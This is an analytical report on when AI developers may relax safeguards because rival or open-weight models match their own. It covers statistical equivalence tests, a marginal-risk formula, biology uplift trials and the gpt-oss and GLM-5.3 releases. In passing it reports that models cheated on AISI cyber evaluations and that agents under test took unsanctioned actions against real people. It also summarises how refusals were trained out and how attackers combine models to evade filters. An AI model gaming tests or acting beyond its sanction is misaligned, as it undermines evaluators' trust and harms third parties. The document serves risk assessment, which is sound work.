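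The lag also varies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A newer comparison limited to hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.AI's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. That is a trade-press forecast, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

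These estimates are most useful for checking claims that an open-weight model is just as capable as a developer's own. They suggest that the world's most capable hacking model would have no open-weight equal for about half a year after its release, so such a claim deserves suspicion if the developer makes it right away. The same claim from a company that is catching up could easily be true.

An open-weight model can trail the frontier by seven months and still be well above a threshold that closed models passed a year ago, because the threshold is fixed while the frontier keeps moving. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026 on AISI's short tasks. If a developer had rated one of those closed models as past its hacking threshold, there would be a fair case that GLM-5.2 had crossed it too. GLM-5.2's weaker results on the networks would count against that conclusion if the threshold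 concerned complete attacks.

The evidence is thinner for biology. None of these comparisons measures whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, and the science questions in CAISI's set are a poor substitute. In October 2026, AISI tested open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biologists. It found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective and selective safeguard, but not necessarily durable against further training. We can infer very little from this about whether a general-purpose model like GLM-5.2 can coach a beginner. A developer claiming that a free model has crossed the weapons-help threshold would have to produce its own biology results or get someone else to produce them.

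### Twelve out of twenty against thirteen

Suppose a developer has done everything right so far and tests its own model and the free model on 20 well-chosen tasks. Its model solves 13, the free model solves 12, and the developer announces that the two are equivalent.

Twenty tasks are a small sample, so each score is compatible with a range of true success rates. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%, and for 13 out of 20 from about 43% to 82%. The near-complete overlap doesn't show that the models are the same, because the interval for the difference between them runs from the free model being 23 percentage points better to its being 32 points worse. If the free model were 32 points worse, the developer's model would be much more dangerous.

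The usual significance test makes the mistake easier. It assumes the models are equal and checks whether the results contradict that. With 20 tasks, few results do. By Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small samples, a free model that solved only 6 tasks would still not be "significantly worse" than one that solved 13. The fewer tasks a developer ran, the more likely it would be to conclude from this test that the models were equal.

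An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and the developer must disprove it. If the margin is 10 points, the developer calculates the 90% interval for the difference and may call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within 10 points either way. Using a 90% interval keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at about 5%. With scores of 12 and 13 out of 20, the interval runs from the free model being 19 points better to 28 points worse, so the developer can't call the models equivalent.

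With 1,000 tasks and the same success rates, 600 successes against 650, the free model would be between roughly 1 and 9 points worse, so the claim would pass. An ordinary significance test would also find a real difference between the two models. The two results are consistent because the free model is slightly worse, but by less than the developer had agreed would matter.

To justify relaxing safeguards, the developer needs to show only that the free model isn't worse by more than the margin, because the argument still holds if it is better. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

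The developer has to base the margin on how much a difference in scores would change the harm, and set it before seeing the results so that it can't be chosen to fit them. A ten-point gap on a general quiz may mean nothing, but the same gap on the one laboratory step where novices fail could separate a model that never produces a working weapon from one that sometimes does.

The number of tasks needed depends on how close the models really are. If both truly solve 60%, the developer needs roughly 400 tasks per model for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin. If its own model is really 5 points better, it needs more than 1,100. Running both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce these numbers, since the models probably fail many of the same tasks. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are a limited substitute for more tasks. AISI's five attempts at each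 of 70 tasks show fairly precisely how a model does on those 70, but leave considerable uncertainty about how it would do on others.

Few collections of dangerous tasks are nearly that large. AISI's set of short hacking tasks has 96. So an honest developer will often have to report that it cannot tell whether two models are equal, in which case the safeguards stay. Large differences take far fewer tasks to establish. K3 never produced a complete working exploit in the 41 attack-writing tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20, a gap that is clear without a thousand tasks.

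Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up when the closed one was not significantly better. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. Their rule is reasonable for tracking a trend, and they published both numbers. But a developer that used the looser rule to justify weakening its safeguards could do so two months earlier than under the stricter one.

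### Common errors

The most frequent error is probably letting a general benchmark stand in for a dangerous skill. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind American ones. The figure comes from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how little near-parity on questions of that kind can tell us about hacking:

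| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 on science questions and ahead of it on mathematics. But CAISI estimates, from a subset of the tasks, that it solves 32% of hacking challenges, well under half as many as GPT-5.5. Similarly, CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but found it only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model at hacking.

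Unequal elicitation can distort a comparison in either direction. A developer's engineers may have worked with their own model for months but give the rival only a standard prompt. The developer may also test an open model through a cheap hosting company that runs it badly, which the WeirdML team thinks may have inflated some estimates of the gap. Mistakes that make the rival look weak lead the developer to keep safeguards it could have dropped. Testing its own model half-heartedly is far more dangerous, because the rival then looks equal and the developer drops safeguards on a model that is really stronger.

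Equal effort is also hard to define. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, so two models that perform equally on a small budget may perform differently on a larger one. The same amount of computing can also differ in price between models. At list prices, a full run at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy roughly 70 tries with V4-Pro for the price of one with either Anthropic model. That would help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded, and it usually stalled early.

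Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a tester has to read what the model did before counting a task as solved.

Some claims rest on a rival's unreleased model, which OpenAI's clause permits, but outsiders can't test such a model to check the claim. Open-weight models raise a similar problem before their weights are released. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and only afterwards as a download. If a developer had cited GLM-5.3 during the first stage, almost nobody could have tested the model.

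The last error is letting a developer judge whether a rival has caught up when it benefits from the answer being yes. The developer also picks the tests, the effort put into them and the margin, so it can do every step honestly and still resolve each close call in its own favour. Committing to these choices in advance reduces the problem, and having someone else make the judgement reduces it further.

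### Who could confirm a claim

AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates to check such a claim. They have private tests, have compared open and closed models, and have tested American hosted models with the safeguards off. A government body can also run weapons tests without publishing the questions, because the questions would help an attacker. A developer could give the tester the written threshold and its margin, and receive a finding that it may quote but cannot edit.

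The findings of both bodies are open to question. CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems, and its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. This might bias it toward finding that Chinese models lag. That bias would be fairly harmless here, since a finding that a rival lags keeps American safeguards in place, but it would matter if a Chinese developer asked for confirmation. CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the US government, which could bias it in the opposite direction. Its reports also need careful reading, because the one on GLM-5.2, for instance, draws on both CAISI's own tests and Z.AI's self-reported results.

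During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed its security. Anyone who tests dangerous models with the safeguards off runs this risk, including a developer working alone to check a rival's model.

Research groups can do part of the checking. Epoch AI publishes its method and data, so anyone can recalculate a claim about general ability or hacking. The 41 attack-writing tasks come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University. Tse and colleagues call for audits of open-weight models with full access to the weights. Any competent laboratory could carry out these audits because the weights are free to download, although few could safely do so for biology.

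The most convincing arrangement would be two testers with different loyalties who agree on the tests beforehand. The K3 assessment came close, because institutes from two countries worked together, but their governments are allies and the model was Chinese. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common testing practice, could in principle supply a wider group of testers.

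A company under commercial pressure will probably object to waiting, but AISI and CAISI published their preliminary K3 results on 23 July, one week after Moonshot released the model. A finding on weapons help would take longer if it required laboratory work with novices, and the developer would have to keep its safeguards in place while it waited.

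## Estimating what safeguards on a hosted model still prevent

Once a developer has checked that another model has the dangerous capability, it can estimate how much harm its own safeguards still prevent. The usual method grew out of a dispute about open-weight models. Some researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and others replied that anyone could find the same information online. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that studies of this kind were analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions. It proposed judging open models by their marginal risk compared with web search, older software and hosted models.

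A developer thinking of relaxing a filter on its own model can estimate how much harm removing the filter would add, given that a capable free model already exists.

### The method and its critics

Kapoor and colleagues adapted six steps from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. For a filter on weapons questions, the steps look like this:

1. Identify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone graduate and a state laboratory need separate analyses.
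2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as police work and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Look for evidence of how much the model adds to the existing risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Better DNA screening, for instance, would lower the danger from every model at once.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

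*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. It also applied its method for estimating marginal risk to two cases. For tools that find security flaws automatically, it judged that open models added little risk, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. That judgement, which assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, has aged now that Kimi K3 has finished a simulated attack on a company network. Marginal-risk estimates therefore need to be dated and redone as models improve.

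Kapoor and colleagues did not think the method was enough to decide a release, because it does not weigh a model's benefits against the added risk and misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, though this is the method's first step.

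*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a way to calculate how much risk a developer adds by deploying a hosted assistant. The developer estimates the risk with the assistant deployed behind safeguards and subtracts the estimated risk without deployment. To gauge the strength of the safeguards, testers measure how long a user would have to search for a way around them, and the developer considers whether that is long enough to deter people.

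The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole approach as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It asks readers to imagine a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. The analogy works well for accidents, since a second careless laboratory adds its own risk of leaks regardless of the first. But for misuse, the value of a refusal depends on how many people then go to another model and how much that model helps them.

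### The calculation

For misuse, a developer needs five numbers:

- N, the number of attempts to build a weapon by people who turn to its model.
- b, the share of those people whom the filter blocks.
- u, the uplift its own model would give them without the filter.
- s, the share of blocked people who switch to another model.
- v, the uplift that the other model gives.

Every blocked person loses u, and those who switch get v instead. So the number of successes that the filter prevents is

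N × b × (u − s × v)

In an example with invented figures, there are 1,000 attempts, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, and a filter blocks 90% of people. Without the filter, the model would add 4 successes. If no other model can help, the filter prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4% = 3.6 of them.

If an equally capable free model is available and 80% of the 900 blocked people switch to it, 720 people get the same help elsewhere. That brings back 2.88 successes, so the filter prevents only 0.72. If the free model gives half the uplift, those 720 people produce 1.44 extra successes, and the filter prevents 2.16.

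The first three numbers set the size of the problem. If N, b or u doubles, the harm prevented doubles too, whether or not a rival exists. What a rival changes is the share of the filter's value that survives, and that share depends only on how many people switch and how good the other model is relative to the developer's own:

| Blocked people who switch | Other model gives equal uplift | Three quarters of the uplift | Half the uplift |
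|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.88 | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.70 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| 95% | 0.18 | 1.04 | 1.89 |

(Successes prevented per 1,000 attempts, out of 3.6 if no alternative exists.)

The filter becomes nearly worthless only in the lower left corner, where almost everyone switches and the other model is just as good. The estimate is also most sensitive there. With an equal substitute, the harm prevented halves to 0.36 if the switching rate is 90% instead of 80%, and doubles to 1.44 if the rate is 60%. A developer who argues that its filter no longer matters is therefore relying on estimates of the switching rate and the substitute's quality in the range where a modest error changes the result most. If a free model is better than the developer's own, the formula can even give a negative result, because the filter sends people to a better tool.

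The share blocked in the formula is a share of people, but testers often count blocked requests. If a filter stops 90% of requests and each new try has an independent chance of passing, 41% of people get a request through within five tries. The filter then blocks 59% of people, and even without any rival it prevents about 2.4 successes instead of 3.6. Suspending an account after the first few refusals keeps the two shares close together.

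### Which baseline to use

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

The invented model from the last example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds without any AI and 5 in 1,000 succeed with the new model unfiltered, which gives the uplift of 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that the developer counts a model as past the threshold if it adds at least 3 successes per 1,000 attempts.

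| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 at baseline | Added by the new model | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Today's hosted rival, with a filter that blocks 90% | 1.4 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Today's hosted rival, filter off | 5 | 0 | No |
| Today's best open-weight model | 3 | 2 | No |

The new model is identical in every row. Compared with the same hosted rival, it looks very dangerous if the developer tests the rival with its filter on and completely harmless if the filter is off. The filtered version is the right comparison here, because most attackers can't get the unfiltered help.

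In Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which gives the comparison a date. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no such date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that safety frameworks suit risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", but it doesn't specify when those tools must have existed.

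*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed the developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already on the market. The paper warns that with post-AI baselines each new model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable, and it recommends that developers state which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other available ones can be useful but should not be the only comparison, because relying on it alone could let risk grow exponentially as more models appear.

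Williams and colleagues point to a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. Like a competitor clause, this principle compares a system with what others have built. But the best existing system sets the standard, which therefore rises as systems improve, whereas under a competitor clause the worst-protected model sets it.

Post-AI baselines are still useful, because a baseline fixed at a past date can't show what a developer's filter achieves this year. By 2030 nearly every new model may be far more capable than the best of 2023. Comparing a new model with the 2023 baseline would then confirm that the capability is dangerous, but it wouldn't show whether a particular filter still stops anyone. A developer therefore needs the fixed baseline for the threshold and a current one for estimating what a safeguard still prevents.

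### What uplift trials have measured

The most direct evidence on u comes from trials that give a model to some people but not others and compare how they do. Early trials were small and mostly on paper. Kapoor and colleagues cite two that found models gave no significant advantage over internet access in finding information for a biological attack. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the research as nascent and often speculative.

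*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on whether access to AI models helps novices with biology tasks. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a stand-in virus, and nobody told them which materials to use.

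Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within chance, with a rough 95% interval ranging from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

People with AI did somewhat better on the individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74-fold, which would mean the models lowered success, to 2.62-fold.

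Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were far lower. At those rates, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also struggled to get good help from the models, which often produced wrong DNA sequences that a novice couldn't recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

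The invented uplift looks high given these results. It is a fivefold increase, from 1 success in 1,000 to 5, while the trial's range for a typical task stops at 2.6-fold. With a 1.4-fold increase, u would be 0.04 percentage points, and the filter would prevent 0.36 successes with no rival and 0.07 if 80% switched to an equal model. On this evidence the developer could worry much less about its filter, but because the uplift is small, not because of the rival.

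However, there are good reasons not to relax safeguards because of one trial. The models it tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later tools make fewer errors with sequences and people are getting better at using them. The trial also made some things easier than they would be in real life, since the laboratory and its supplies were already there.

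Effects have been much larger in computer-based trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

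Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence on b, the share of people whom a filter blocks. Almost 90% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is self-reported, and the test questions are milder than a request for a weapon, so filters aimed at weapons may not have been triggered. The result is still a reason to test whether b is 90% before using that value in the formula.

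Both trials compared AI with no AI, so neither measured v. A developer with a rival needs to know how much its model helps novices compared with the free one. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still fail to measure open models systematically against existing tools and proprietary models. A third group using the open-weight model would supply the missing comparison, but if about 5% of people succeed anyway, as in the laboratory trial, detecting an uplift of 0.4 percentage points would take nearly 50,000 people per group. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, yields more information from a small trial, but a developer would still have to estimate v from test scores and expert judgement.

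### From uplift to deaths

A developer cannot tell from uplift alone, even when it is well measured, how much harm is at stake. Righetti (2025), also a senior author of the laboratory trial, tried to estimate the harm for one scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In that scenario, a lone person or very small group starts an epidemic. His model multiplies six estimates: how many people of each type exist, how many could make a virus, how many of those would get past the police and other obstacles, how many would try, how often an attack would take off, and how many people would then die.

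Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a further 10% of people with a science degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack. The number of people able to do it would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the additional people belong to groups that he thinks are much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

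A filter that blocks 90% of people would prevent 10,800 of those 12,000 additional expected deaths a year if those blocked could get no help elsewhere. If 80% of them switched to a model that gave the same uplift, the filter would prevent about 2,200, and if that model gave half the uplift, about 6,500. These figures assume that every attacker starts with the developer's model and that deaths fall in proportion to uplift. Even so, a filter that has lost four fifths of its value can still be worth keeping, because each successful attack could kill so many people.

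Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI help is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimate and gave a somewhat lower one, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities. These forecasts all show a several-fold increase, but they are judgements about events with almost no history.

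Uplift may also raise the risk of outbreaks less than the formula implies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if someone repeated the laboratory trial and found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill is one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak. The number of attempts is even more uncertain, because serious ones are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate by counting. Righetti's central figures imply that without AI, there would be roughly one attempt a century by a lone person able to make an epidemic virus.

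### Whether a blocked person would really switch

The remaining term is s, the share who switch. Kapoor and colleagues' example of fake sexual images is a reason to doubt developers' usual argument that offering help does no harm if it is available anyway. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but most people who would have misused it didn't have the skill. Open image models that people had tuned to a particular victim made the images easy for anyone to produce, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable.

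Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold before a developer can drop its safeguards without adding to misuse. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They argue from plausibility and offer no measured switching rates, so their work gives a developer reasons to lower s but no estimate of how much.

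Not knowing about less restricted models may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, since a person determined enough to build a weapon will probably search for a model that won't refuse. It matters more for impulsive or half-committed people, who may use the well-known product already on their phone.

A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware or a hosting company, and someone has to set it up. Williams and colleagues think this could make switching from a closed model fairly costly, but the open model may still be cheaper to use, as DeepSeek's was in AISI's hacking tests. A programmer can set up the tools in an afternoon. A biology student without those skills may give up, or may find that somebody has put a version with the refusals removed on a website.

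Reliability affects v more than s. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. If the hosted model gets someone through each of five steps 90% of the time, and the free model 80% of the time, the chances of getting through all five are 59% and 33%. Two models that perform similarly on single questions can therefore differ by almost half in their chance of getting someone through a whole project, which moves the filter from the left column of the table to the right.

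An attacker can also use both models. Suppose either one alone gives an uplift of 0.4 points and the two together give 0.5, because each corrects some of the other's mistakes. If the developer drops its filter, the 720 people who had switched gain another 0.1 points each, and the 180 who had not switched gain 0.4 each. That adds 1.44 successes, twice the 0.72 from the simple formula. Combining models also weakens filters. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers may use several models to get round the safeguards on any one of them. They could presumably do this by planning with the free model and sending the hosted one only fragments that look harmless.

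Removing the filter may also increase the number of attempts. Righetti assumes that the share of able science graduates who try doubles once AI can coach people through the work. If a well-known product without a filter drew in 100 more people per 1,000, each with a 0.5% chance of success, they would add an expected 0.5 successes. A developer that compares only blocked people with switchers leaves these newcomers out.

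### Detection

The operator of a hosted model can see who is using it, which the developer of an open-weight model normally can't. Kapoor and colleagues note that some visibility remains when people use an open model through a hosting company, because the company knows which model it is running and could cooperate with the developer.

The formula leaves out the value of detection, which comes from the police stopping people who might otherwise succeed with another model. If monitoring in the worked example leads to the discovery of 5% of the 900 blocked people, that is 45 people. With an equally capable free model available, 36 of them would have switched to it and had a 0.5% chance of success each, and the other 9 would have carried on with a 0.1% chance each. Stopping all 45 prevents another 0.19 successes, which raises the total from 0.72 to 0.91. The 5% is invented, like the other figures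 in the example, and it would be much lower for a careful attacker with a false name.

Refusing and detecting can work against each other. A refusal warns the person and may lead them to leave a service that keeps records and run a model on a computer that doesn't. A developer that refuses requests but never looks at who made them gives up most of the advantage of hosting. For known weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for restrictions on what the model will do "and/or" quick detection of violations, so a developer could use either or both. They also call for a strong case that people can't easily get round these measures.

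This gives a developer an order for relaxing safeguards, if its estimates support relaxing any. Refusals that a capable free model has made nearly useless would come first. Monitoring remains more useful, since the free model offers no substitute for it, as do identity checks for people who get fuller access. The argument for monitoring is stronger for weapons than for hacking. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders and attackers both routinely look for security flaws, so a hosted service that monitors for this will struggle to tell them apart.

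## Deciding whether to release open weights that match existing ones

A developer can't take back published weights if its comparison with a rival turns out to be wrong, whereas it could restore a relaxed filter on a hosted model the following week. Publishing also lets anyone download weights they would otherwise have to steal.

Comparison with existing models also sounds most convincing for open releases. If people can already download an equally capable model, an attacker seems to gain nothing from another one, since the safeguards on either can be removed. But the developer may be wrong that the models match, and nobody can correct that mistake after release. Even if the models do match, the new one becomes part of the baseline that the next developer will use to judge its own release.

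Supporters of release can reply that "irreversible" overstates the damage. If another company would have published an equally capable model five months later anyway, the earlier release gives attackers only five extra months. This reply works if the other company would have gone ahead whatever anyone else did, but if it was waiting for a comparable model to be public, the earlier release helped to cause the later one.

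### The tests behind gpt-oss

OpenAI made this decision in August 2025, when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from a model that anyone can alter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. The tests assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

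The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles.

For biology, OpenAI compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It used a version of o3 with refusals removed to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI's tests covered planning an attack, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. For hacking, OpenAI compared the altered model only with o3.

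| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Biology, SecureBio's tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | Not compared |

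Without the extra training or the browser, gpt-oss did no better or only slightly better than an existing open-weight model on most of the biology tests. Even the altered version fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. In the simulated networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as bad time management and giving up too early. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably expose the attacker.

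OpenAI altered its own model but left the open rivals as they were, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. That bias counted against release. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight here than in its earlier releases, reasoning that it would have no real way to intervene afterwards. This reasoning is slightly odd, because being unable to intervene is also a reason to care about absolute risk. OpenAI considered both kinds of risk. The altered model performed at or below the level of o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold, and similar open-weight models already existed. Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release, which also rested on OpenAI's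 wider review.

The first finding matters most for anyone who wants to cite gpt-oss as a precedent. OpenAI believed the model was below the threshold, and the existence of similar models was a supporting reason for releasing it. The release is therefore not a precedent for releasing a model above the threshold on the grounds that others already exceed it. OpenAI's policy requires limits on the use of a model at High, and it is hard to see how a downloadable model could meet that requirement.

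The study also doesn't show how close gpt-oss came to the High threshold, because a model can be no better than one below High and still be near the threshold. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In a warning that applies to their own method, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could raise the frontier to High or Critical without any one of them standing out.

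### How the baseline moved within a year

The open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison would now be a poor guide to what an attacker can download. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Within weeks CAISI found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 at hacking, and in August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3.

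Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports scores on ExploitBench, the public test of how far a model gets in writing working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, Kimi K3 32.2 and GLM-5.3 54.4. If another company had released an open-weight model scoring 54 in early August, it would have scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3, which attackers could already download. A month later, releasing the same model would have added nothing to the score attackers could already get from GLM-5.3.

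Z.AI also reports in the model card that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from additional training. So everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the raw material for a model that scores more than twice as high at writing attacks. OpenAI's extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Z.AI's gains limit how far that result generalises. Z.AI presumably spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and gpt-oss may have had less room to improve. Still, a government could match Z.AI's effort, and testing a model on its release day would not show what that effort might produce.

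### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August, giving vetted security partners access first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed a weight release on safety grounds before.

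In its model card, Z.AI called the model's hacking ability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected. Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, so Z.AI must have expected it to get better at hacking, though the speed may have surprised it.

Whether GLM-5.3 matched existing models depends on which test one picks, even within Z.AI's own figures:

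| Test | GLM-5.3 | Best earlier open-weight score listed | Anthropic's Fable 5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.3% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (writing attacks) | 54.4 | 32.2 (Kimi K3) | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit) | 105 | 36 (Kimi K3) | 181 |

GLM-5.3 matched several other models at finding flaws, but it was far ahead of every other open-weight model in the table at turning a flaw into a working attack, which is closer to the harm. A developer could have cited the top row to argue that the release was harmless, or any row to attract customers. Developers publish such tables to show that their model beats its rivals, so they can hardly use the same skill as evidence that releasing it changes nothing.

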